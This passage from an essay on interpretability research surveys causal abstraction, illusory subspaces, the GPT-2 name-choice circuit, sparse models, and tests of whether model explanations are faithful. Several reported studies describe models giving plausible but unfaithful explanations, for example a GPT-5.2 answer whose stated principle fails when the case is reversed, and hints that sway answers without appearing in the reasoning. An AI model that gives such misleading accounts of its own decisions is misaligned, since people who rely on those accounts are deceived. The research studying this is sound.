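Every swap now gives the predicted output, even if the network never computes x + y. The map computes what the algorithm would do and selects a state that makes the network do the same. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every output can be reached from every layer. It shows only that a perfect map exists. Such a map is in effect an enormous lookup table, so we might doubt that anyone could find one in practice.

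Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The task was to choose between two people's names. In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

Using small neural networks as maps, the researchers got the predicted result from 100% of swaps in models with random weights, which had no training and couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly before, during and after that point, so its score couldn't be used to tell whether the model had learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

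The choice of map also affected conclusions about where a variable was. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the intermediate variables were harder to find with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a more complex map, the difference between layers disappeared.

### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

Linear maps can also mislead, even when the map is a single direction in the model's state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number through three units, left, middle and right. For an input of 1, their values are 1, 0 and 1. For an input of 5, they are 5, 0 and 5. The output is twice the middle unit plus the right unit.

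The left unit is disconnected, so changing it never affects the output. The middle unit is dormant. Changing it would affect the output, but it is 0 in every ordinary run. Only the right unit passes the number to the output. If we run the network on 1 and replace the right unit's value with 5, the output is 5.

Now we swap along a direction that combines the left and middle units equally. Their sum is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the swap adds 4 in total, 2 to each unit. The state becomes 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the right unit gives the same output, but this swap produces it through a pathway that the network never uses. The difference between the sums came from the left unit, and the swap used it to activate the middle one.

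Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small when it chose between two names. The model normally gives the correct name a logit about 3.5 higher on average than the other name, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. They swapped states between prompts that had the names in opposite orders, so a successful swap should give the wrong name the higher logit.

| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | How often the model chose the wrong name |
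|---|---|---|
| All activity inside the small network at layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that activity | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the model's main state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping all of the small network's activity slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping just one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed its disconnected part. The direction in the model's main state kept most of its effect under the same test, as we'd expect if the model really uses it.

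The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. Other researchers had found they could change which city a model names for a landmark by editing weights that didn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method that found these directions, a method several of them had developed. They argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, raising the right unit by 2 and lowering the middle one by 1 leaves the output unchanged. The right unit's direction therefore has a disconnected part too, and when they removed that part, only 20% of the swap's effect remained.

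That figure depends on their having left the remaining direction shorter than before. If we restore its length to 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for a swap requires, it keeps its whole effect. But the suspect direction also keeps its whole effect when we restore its length, and without the restoration it keeps 40%, more than the good direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this network, but that doesn't make it useless for GPT-2, where it clearly separated the two directions.

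They also reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and that the three-unit network is a case of this, so both descriptions of it are true. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example, since different axes would make the suspect direction the one that carries the number. In GPT-2, though, the new axes would have to mix activity from different components of the model.

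The other dispute is about how to interpret the 4.2%. Wu and colleagues report swaps that succeed about 85% of the time in their own work on another model, and they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same choice. Three components that each removed half of the difference would together change the token, although none could alone.

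The logit difference is the better measure for a question about two tokens, because an explanation of the odds should include anything that changes them. But the −8% is more important. If swapping all of the activity at that layer doesn't weaken the correct name, then the information about name order there wasn't helping the model choose it. As Wu and colleagues say, it is a real fact about GPT-2 that somebody could change the token using the suspect direction, but this doesn't explain why the model emitted one name rather than the other in an ordinary run.

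### Attempts to narrow the field

Limiting researchers to linear maps prevents the perfect matches with untrained models, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify the limit. They cite evidence that models encode some information in other ways, such as arranging the days of the week in a circle. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may compute part of the answer themselves. The limit wouldn't have helped in the other cases, because the suspect direction in GPT-2 was linear and the readings of XOR circuits used single neurons.

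We could instead require an explanation to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low, though it had done well on new sentences with familiar names. The choice of new inputs therefore matters. Testing on new inputs is a good way to detect a map that has memorised its examples, but it has limits. The suspect direction in the three-unit network would pass, because it gives the predicted output for every pair of numbers. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation already fitted to all four can't be tested on new ones.

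The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion using different quantities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a model gave the same predictions for every possible intervention, it would be hard to say what we'd gain by choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues also note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But we can't accept both readings of M and N on these grounds, because they differ on six of the nine combinations.

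### Compatible descriptions

Different explanations of the same token can all be true. If we ask why Claude 3.5 Haiku emitted "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", we could answer that the question was about a city in Texas, that the model represented the state before choosing a capital, or that certain features raised the logit of "Austin". The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished similar levels of explanation: what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out.

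We still have to check that the two levels of explanation fit together. Replacing Texas with California in the description of the procedure should correspond to a particular change in the features, and the new output should be "Sacramento" under both explanations. If both conditions hold, the explanations are compatible, and we can use whichever suits the person asking.

### Redundant causes

Sometimes two parts of a model could each produce the same token, so removing either part leaves the token unchanged. Suppose a model favours "blue" over "purple" because two parts each add 3 to the logit difference, while everything else subtracts 1. In another model, a main part adds 3, and a backup adds 3 only if the main part fails. Makelov and colleagues cite work that found such backups in language models.

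| Intervention | Lead of "blue" with two active routes | Lead of "blue" with a main route and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Remove one active route | 2 | 2 |
| Remove both routes | −1 | −1 |
| Remove one active route and hold the other at its original value | 2 | −1 |

When two routes are active, removing one lowers the logit difference from 5 to 2, which shows that it mattered even though the model still favours "blue". When the second route is only a backup, removing the main route leaves the difference unchanged, and we might wrongly conclude that the main route played no part. We can measure its contribution by removing it while holding the backup at its original value of 0.

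When a model has redundant routes to "blue", removing one would not make it emit "purple", but we can still explain why it favoured "blue". If both routes are active, the explanation should include both. If one is a backup, it should include the main route, and add the backup only if somebody wants to know how to change the token.

### Real rivals

The two researchers' explanations of "malignant" are incompatible, because they imply different behavior in cases the researchers haven't tried. But the doctor can keep the part of her answer about the effect of replacing "irregular" with "smooth" in her report. She can measure that effect by running the model on both versions, and the result is the same whichever researcher is right about the steps in between. Joshi and colleagues call such a quantity identifiable, meaning that the evidence fixes its value even when several explanations remain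 possible.

To separate the two accounts, she could compare two reports of a smooth, harmless lump, one that also mentions an irregular heartbeat and one that mentions a regular heartbeat. If "irregular" makes the model more likely to predict bad news whatever the word describes, the logit of "malignant" relative to "benign" should be higher for the first report. If the effect requires "irregular" and "margin" together, it shouldn't be. This comparison would be a better test than another hundred reports about margins.

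The researchers could also test the internal step by copying the state that supposedly carries "bad news" from the report of an irregular heartbeat into a run on a report of a smooth margin. They would also need the kind of matched control that Eftekharizadeh recommends, here a state from the report of a regular heartbeat. Suppose the state from the irregular heartbeat shifts the logit difference by 0.9 towards "malignant", and the state from the regular one shifts it by 0.8. Then only 0.1 of the shift depends on the word "irregular", and this test gives the "bad news" account little support. If the shifts were 0.9 and 0.1, the researcher who prefers "suspicious growth" would have to explain why an irregular heartbeat made the model favour "malignant".

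## Whether an explanation can be both complete and short

Suppose the heartbeat test counts against the "bad news" account, so the doctor accepts that her model treated the irregular margin as a sign of a suspicious growth. That explanation is short enough for her to remember and repeat to a colleague. But the model may also have used the patient's age, the length of the report and dozens of weak associations between words, and nobody would read an explanation that listed them all.

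Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that a kilobyte can't hold what terabytes of weights do is about whole models. A single choice might still have a short explanation that leaves out nothing important. Researchers have tested this in unusual detail on GPT-2 Small's choice between two people's names, the task on which Makelov and colleagues found their suspect direction.

### Twenty-six heads for two names

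Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small prefers the right name, here "Mary", 99.3% of the time. A person could do the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and giving the other. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does much the same, using 26 of its 144 attention heads:

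1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. At the end of the prompt, "S-inhibition" heads read this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it, which raises its logit.

They found the heads by working backwards from the logits. For each head, they substituted the output it would have had on a prompt with three unrelated names, let the change affect only the later parts of the model they were testing, and measured the logit difference. They also checked that the name movers copy names. When a name mover processed a name, that name was among the five tokens whose logits it raised most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

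Some of the 26 heads don't fit the three steps neatly. Two lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because hedging reduces the penalty for mistakes in training. Eight others normally do little copying but take over if the name movers fail.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by fixing every other head at its average output, a method called mean ablation. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the two opposing heads and the eight backups, came even closer to the full model, so the less complete explanation scored better on this measure.

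The researchers therefore added a harder test, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike even after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and a search for bad cases showed that the circuit is incomplete by this test. For some subsets, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original difference.

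The count of 26 also excludes the small networks that follow the attention steps, because the researchers kept all of them running. Removing any one of these except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, kept all 26 heads and deleted 30% of the neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. The name movers' contributions changed sign, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. The 26 heads therefore favour "Mary" only with help that the explanation leaves out. Deleting so many neurons does severe damage, so we can't infer from this result what those neurons do in an ordinary run.

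### The prompts that the model gets wrong

GPT-2 Small makes mistakes on this task too, and a complete explanation should cover them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. They then checked whether Wang and colleagues' circuit, and three that automated methods had found, made the same choices as the full model. Under mean ablation, the results were as follows:

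| Circuit | Size | Same choice when GPT-2 was right | Same choice when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |

With only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer instead. The rule "choose the name that appears once" would reproduce none of GPT-2's errors, but it would still agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of all prompts. The 26 heads agree with GPT-2 on about 98.8%. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a circuit describes the model rather than the task.

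Errors tend to be close calls, so a slightly inaccurate circuit might flip them by accident. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with equally close successes, the 26 heads still matched 94.9% of the successes but only 14.8% of the errors. Closeness mattered more on a set of science questions, where a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, below its 54.9% for errors. Circuits often match errors less well than successes, but one for completing Python documentation matched errors slightly better.

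Accounting for the missing errors makes the explanation longer. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the 26 heads, each a head at a particular position in the prompt, and chose 63. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on successes fell by 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Adding a constant in favour of the repeated name, which lost as many successes, reproduced 20.4%. The additions clearly captured something about the model, but they raised the number of parts from 26 to 89, and the longer explanation still missed about a quarter of the errors.

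One of the recovered errors comes from the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". GPT-2 predicts "Courtney", but the original circuit predicts "Sara". According to Zhang and colleagues, the added heads pass on information about the object, "bone", which alters how the S-inhibition heads read the record of the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads then fail to stop the name movers from attending to "Courtney" and copying it.

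The evidence for this route pools all 137 newly recovered errors. Feeding the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit made it choose the wrong name in 120 of them. Replacing the information from the object with what the word "snack" would have supplied made the longer circuit give the right name in 107. Holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed removed 68 of those 107 corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads. We still don't know which property of a bone matters.

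The three-step rule cannot explain why the model wrongly emitted "Courtney" rather than "Sara", because the rule favours "Sara". This short explanation works only when the model is correct, and few people would ask for an explanation then.

Zhang and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient. A circuit that explains the model's choices has to make the same choices, but a circuit can also make them for the wrong reasons. In one experiment on multiple-choice questions, they added a fixed correction to the logit of each answer letter in a circuit for Qwen-2.5. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 38.5% to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on successes. The correction doesn't describe anything inside the model, yet a researcher who looked only at the scores would think the explanation had improved.

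### Many small rules

The three-step rule was at least a good summary of what usually happens, but some behaviour may have no such summary. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) looked for the procedure language models use for arithmetic and found what they call a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raise the logits of the answers that fit. No single neuron computes the answer. The model usually produces the right number because more of these heuristics raise its logit than raise the logit of any other number.

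Here is how four such rules, with invented sizes, might combine on "226 − 68 =":

| Rule | Added to "158" | Added to "148" | Added to "157" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The answer is even | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The answer is below 250 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The model emitted 158 rather than 148 because of a rule about the range, and 158 rather than 157 because of a rule about the last digit. Each explanation takes one line and leaves out the rules that support both numbers equally, as the explanation for "barking" rather than "crying" left out "from".

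To explain how the model subtracts in general, however, we would need the whole list of rules. A statement such as "it subtracts the units and borrows from the tens" would be shorter and easier to follow, but false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of separate paths for the size and last digit of a sum is also consistent with a list of rules. Nikankin and colleagues link the models' mistakes to weaker support for the right answer, so the list would also help explain errors. By ARC's surprise accounting, a long list can be the best explanation available, even if a person couldn't keep it in mind.

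### Parts that compensate

When a researcher removes part of a model, other parts can compensate. This self-repair makes it harder to tell which parts belong in an explanation. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

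Dropout can't fully explain self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed whole attention layers and found that later layers compensated, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text rather than a special task. Self-repair was common but imperfect. It varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

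Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to the rescaling that models apply to the final state before computing the logits. Suppose one head supplies 3 of a logit difference of 5. Removing it makes the state smaller, so the model scales up what remains. If it does so by a quarter, the other parts' contribution rises from 2 to 2.5, and the measured effect of removing the head is 2.5 rather than 3. The test underestimates the head even though no other part has taken over its role.

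An ablation can therefore understate a component's role for either reason. Holding everything else at its original value, as with the backup for "blue", corrects for both, but it doesn't show what the ablated model would actually emit.

The necessary length of a complete explanation also depends on its aim. Wang and colleagues included the eight backup heads because they wanted the circuit to match the model even after parts were disabled. A user who asks why GPT-2 emitted "Mary" in an ordinary run doesn't need to know about the backup heads that did nothing in that run.

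### Models with fewer connections

If ordinary models are too tangled to explain briefly, we could train less tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to trace. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two tokens.

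One choice is whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers' diagram shows all 12 nodes and 9 connections of the circuit for this choice. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

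The circuit does the task almost perfectly when every other node is fixed at its average, and removing it from the model severely harms performance. It also shows that the model emitted a double mark rather than a single one because the text opened with a double mark, which made the copied signal positive.

In a second circuit, the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The same brackets change this average less in a longer list, so the model should start to treat long nested lists as flat. The researchers checked this prediction, and the full sparse model did make the mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Wang and colleagues had also used their circuit to find that mentioning "Mary" a second time raised GPT-2's error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, but they admit that somebody could have found those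 prompts without the circuit. The bracket prediction is more impressive because it is harder to guess from the task.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation-mark circuit. Gao and colleagues' simplified diagram of it has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They studied three circuits closely, choosing ones that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On average across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

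Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a given size, a sparser model is easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems, but hope to build some at the level of GPT-3, from 2020. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at every layer. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's output in the expected direction, though they call these results preliminary.

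### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit is only useful if the full model works in the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiments on models trained on simple stories and also found that circuits in the sparse models were usually smaller. But pruning, which deletes nodes until only a small circuit remains, could also produce circuits for things the model doesn't do.

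Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that would do a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but it was still small enough for someone to draw and explain.

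Another test used sentences with two names of opposite genders, where the model had to choose a pronoun for the first. A circuit can do this by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing the opposite gender. The two methods give different answers only when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero.

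Drori blames the pruning rather than sparse training. A comment on the post suggests that if we can delete many nodes at once, we can choose ones whose effects would cancel in just the right way, and get almost any output from the few that remain. Drori's circuits may be more prone to this than OpenAI's, because he set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though choosing a pronoun would then have taken about 100 nodes, which is a lot for such a simple choice.

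Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without first choosing a task. They remove a single weight, find where in a large body of text the predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule for those places. The rule must account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on text that wasn't used to write it, and it can't apply to more than half of all positions. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights reliably had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

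Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the working weights in the sparse models still lack a short description of when they matter. Such a description also doesn't explain what a weight does when it matters. So even these models are far from having a complete explanation made of short parts, although individual choices, such as the quotation mark, may have one.

Small circuits may also be possible without retraining the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that ordinary neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. That removes one reason to study a replacement model, but circuits this sparse can still be too big to read.

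### Concepts built into the model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, developed at the company Guide Labs. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and is not sparse. The model passes its final state through a layer of labelled concepts before computing the logits. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained the model to represent them. Because the layer only adds things up, every logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the labelled concepts and from whatever the labels don't cover.

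Yin and Neubig's erasure method measures a prompt word's influence by replacing the word with zeros, an input that did not occur in GPT-2's training. Removing a word is a fairer test of its influence on Steerling, because that model also learned by filling in hidden words.

Guide Labs claims that adding the concept layer carries only a small performance penalty. On average, Steerling's benchmark scores are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty didn't grow with scale, and the company's measures of interpretability improved. These are the developers' own measurements, and Steerling, with 8 billion weights, is small by current standards. Still, the penalty is far smaller than for sparse models.

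The explanation also covers less of the computation. Suppose Steerling emits "benign" rather than "malignant", and a concept called "harmless finding" contributed 1.8 to the logit difference. The sum is exact, but it has the same limits as the +3, −1.5 and +0.5 for "blue" and "purple". It doesn't show how the network got from "smooth margin" to "harmless finding", because that happened before the concept layer. The doctor can get a short account of such a model's last step, and that account is complete if the unlabelled part is small.

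### Two hours for one prompt

Finding a readable explanation takes work, even when one exists. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) quotes a podcast's estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse the attribution graph for one prompt. This figure is second-hand and from a single source, but it seems plausible given how much labelling and grouping people do by hand. At that rate, explaining every token in a 1,000-token answer would take one person about a year of full-time work. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts, so many of those hours would produce nothing useful.

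Birardi's program does much of the labelling automatically. It runs each feature on several related prompts and groups the features that respond in similar ways, which takes minutes. A typical prompt yields 30 to 50 labelled groups instead of more than 600 unlabelled features. But on five prompts for a small Gemma model, the share of the prompt's influence on the target that passed through the graph's features fell from 70% to 54%, so the version short enough to read left almost half of that influence unexplained. Birardi also didn't test the groups by intervening on them, so we can't be sure that they describe steps the model actually takes.

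The hours of work are easier to justify if an explanation covers more than one token. A day of work on the quotation-mark circuit produces an explanation of the sparse model's choice that applies whenever the same situation comes up, while two hours on an attribution graph produce an explanation of one token after one prompt.

### Tokens that follow long reasoning

Suppose the doctor's model writes a 2,000-token chain of thought that ends with "so the lump is harmless", and then emits "benign". The last step is easy to explain, because almost any model would emit "benign" after that sentence. This explanation is short and may be nearly complete for that step, but the doctor wants to know how the model came to write the sentence.

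Tracing every earlier token would take far too long, so researchers have started to use whole sentences as the unit of analysis. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and let the model continue from there many times. They compare the final answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence. The model often rephrases the original sentence, so they count only the continuations whose replacement sentence has a different meaning.

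For example, suppose that 90% of continuations end in "benign" when the model has written "the margin is the most important finding here", and 55% do when it has written something else. The sentence raises the odds of "benign" from about 1.2 to 1 up to 9 to 1, a shift of 2 on the logit scale. Most sentences would shift the odds very little. Bogdan and colleagues found that the influential ones, which they call thought anchors, were often sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered something.

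A handful of anchors could be a short explanation of a long piece of reasoning. This method needs no access to the weights, but it does need a lot of computing. With 100 sentences, 100 continuations from each, and an average of 1,000 tokens per continuation, explaining one answer requires generating 10 million tokens.

Reasoning can also compensate for a missing part, much as the name-mover heads do. If we remove a sentence about the margin, the model may make the same point three sentences later, and the removed sentence will seem unimportant. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by resampling until the idea stops coming back. Some planning sentences were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

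The same researchers also studied hints that changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, like the professor's remark in the doctor's prompt. The hints slightly influenced many sentences, and the effect built up as the reasoning went on. If they removed the hint partway through, the text already written kept pushing the model towards the same answer.

In such a case no single sentence changed the answer, and a list of anchors would leave out the main cause. The doctor can still get a short answer by deleting the professor's remark and rerunning the whole prompt many times. She might learn that the remark raised the chance of "benign" from 60% to 85%. She would then know how much the remark mattered, but not how it affected the answer through 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

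## How a reader can tell an adequate explanation from a description

Rerunning a long prompt many times takes effort, and the doctor may not think she needs to. When she asks the model why it emitted "benign", it answers that a smooth margin usually means a harmless lump. This explanation is clear, medically sensible and easy to remember, so it would probably satisfy her even if the model had emitted "benign" mainly because of the professor's remark.

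### Why satisfaction misleads

People often feel that they understand something until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out step by step how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. The drop was larger for devices than for film plots or facts such as the names of capital cities. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people can see a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A neatly labelled attribution graph may well lead readers to make the same mistake.

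Technical detail can also make a poor explanation more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people short accounts of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. The bad ones mostly restated the finding. Some participants saw explanations that included an irrelevant remark about the brain. Novices and students on a neuroscience course found explanations with the remark more satisfying, especially the bad ones, but experts did not. A phrase like "a feature at layer 17 was strongly active" could easily impress a reader in the same way. The reader can guard against this by deleting the phrase and checking whether the rest still explains the token.

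An explanation can sound right even when the choice it explains was never made. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments from 2005 in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly switched the photographs. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. These reasons were worded much like genuine ones, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they had recorded the original choice.

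In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it represents the model's reasoning. They argue that we shouldn't judge faithfulness by people's opinions of an explanation, because people don't know how the model reasoned. Comparing the explanation with one written by a person has the same problem. For example, a doctor can confirm that a smooth margin suggests a lump is harmless, but her medical knowledge isn't evidence that a model that classifies lumps relied on the margin.

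A reader needs a way to find out if an explanation is wrong, and many systems don't offer one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 34 explanation systems that found most of their explanations shallow. Systems that users could question and adapt helped them most but were the least common.

### Predicting answers to changed prompts

If an explanation conveys the model's criterion, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, we would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Their test goes as follows:

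1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People decide what answer the explanation implies for each one, and discard the questions for which it implies nothing.
4. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and count how often it gives the implied answer. They call this share the explanation's precision.

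GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was reasonable as an account of Morocco, but it was misleading about GPT-4 because it implied that the second answer would also be yes.

On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where chance would give about 50%. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had a correlation of only about 0.01 with precision, although different raters' scores had a correlation of 0.39 with each other. Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore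 not make those explanations any more accurate about its behaviour.

A precision of 80% doesn't show that readers learned anything from the explanation, however. They might have predicted just as well from the model's original answer and their own general knowledge. Later studies therefore measure a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a 2026 paper on this design, the predictor makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of what was possible:

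normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real datasets. The two patients in a pair, for example, might differ only in age and cholesterol. Five other language models made the predictions. The gain is the fraction by which prediction errors fall, so if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. The gain was positive for every model tested, ranging from 11% to 37%.

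Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the principle.

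Some failures come from random sampling, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimate that a predictor who knew the most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of 78%. The gain from the explanations was 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family, which the researchers reasonably treat as evidence of self-knowledge. But the unrelated models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned didn't depend on the explainer having access to the model's processing. Passing this test shows that an explanation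 is useful for prediction, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation reports what happened inside the model.

The results also depend on who makes the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers before and after reading its explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700. The gain is as small as the ones Yin and Neubig found with highlighted words. Participants sometimes changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that didn't determine the model's next answer.

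Language models in the same study improved far more, by about 15 points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one, averaged over three explained models. The judges could decline to predict, and some of the improvement may be because they did so less often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. Simulators in automated tests can also bypass explanations, as the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states. For instance, a capable simulator might answer the new question itself and assume that the other model would agree.

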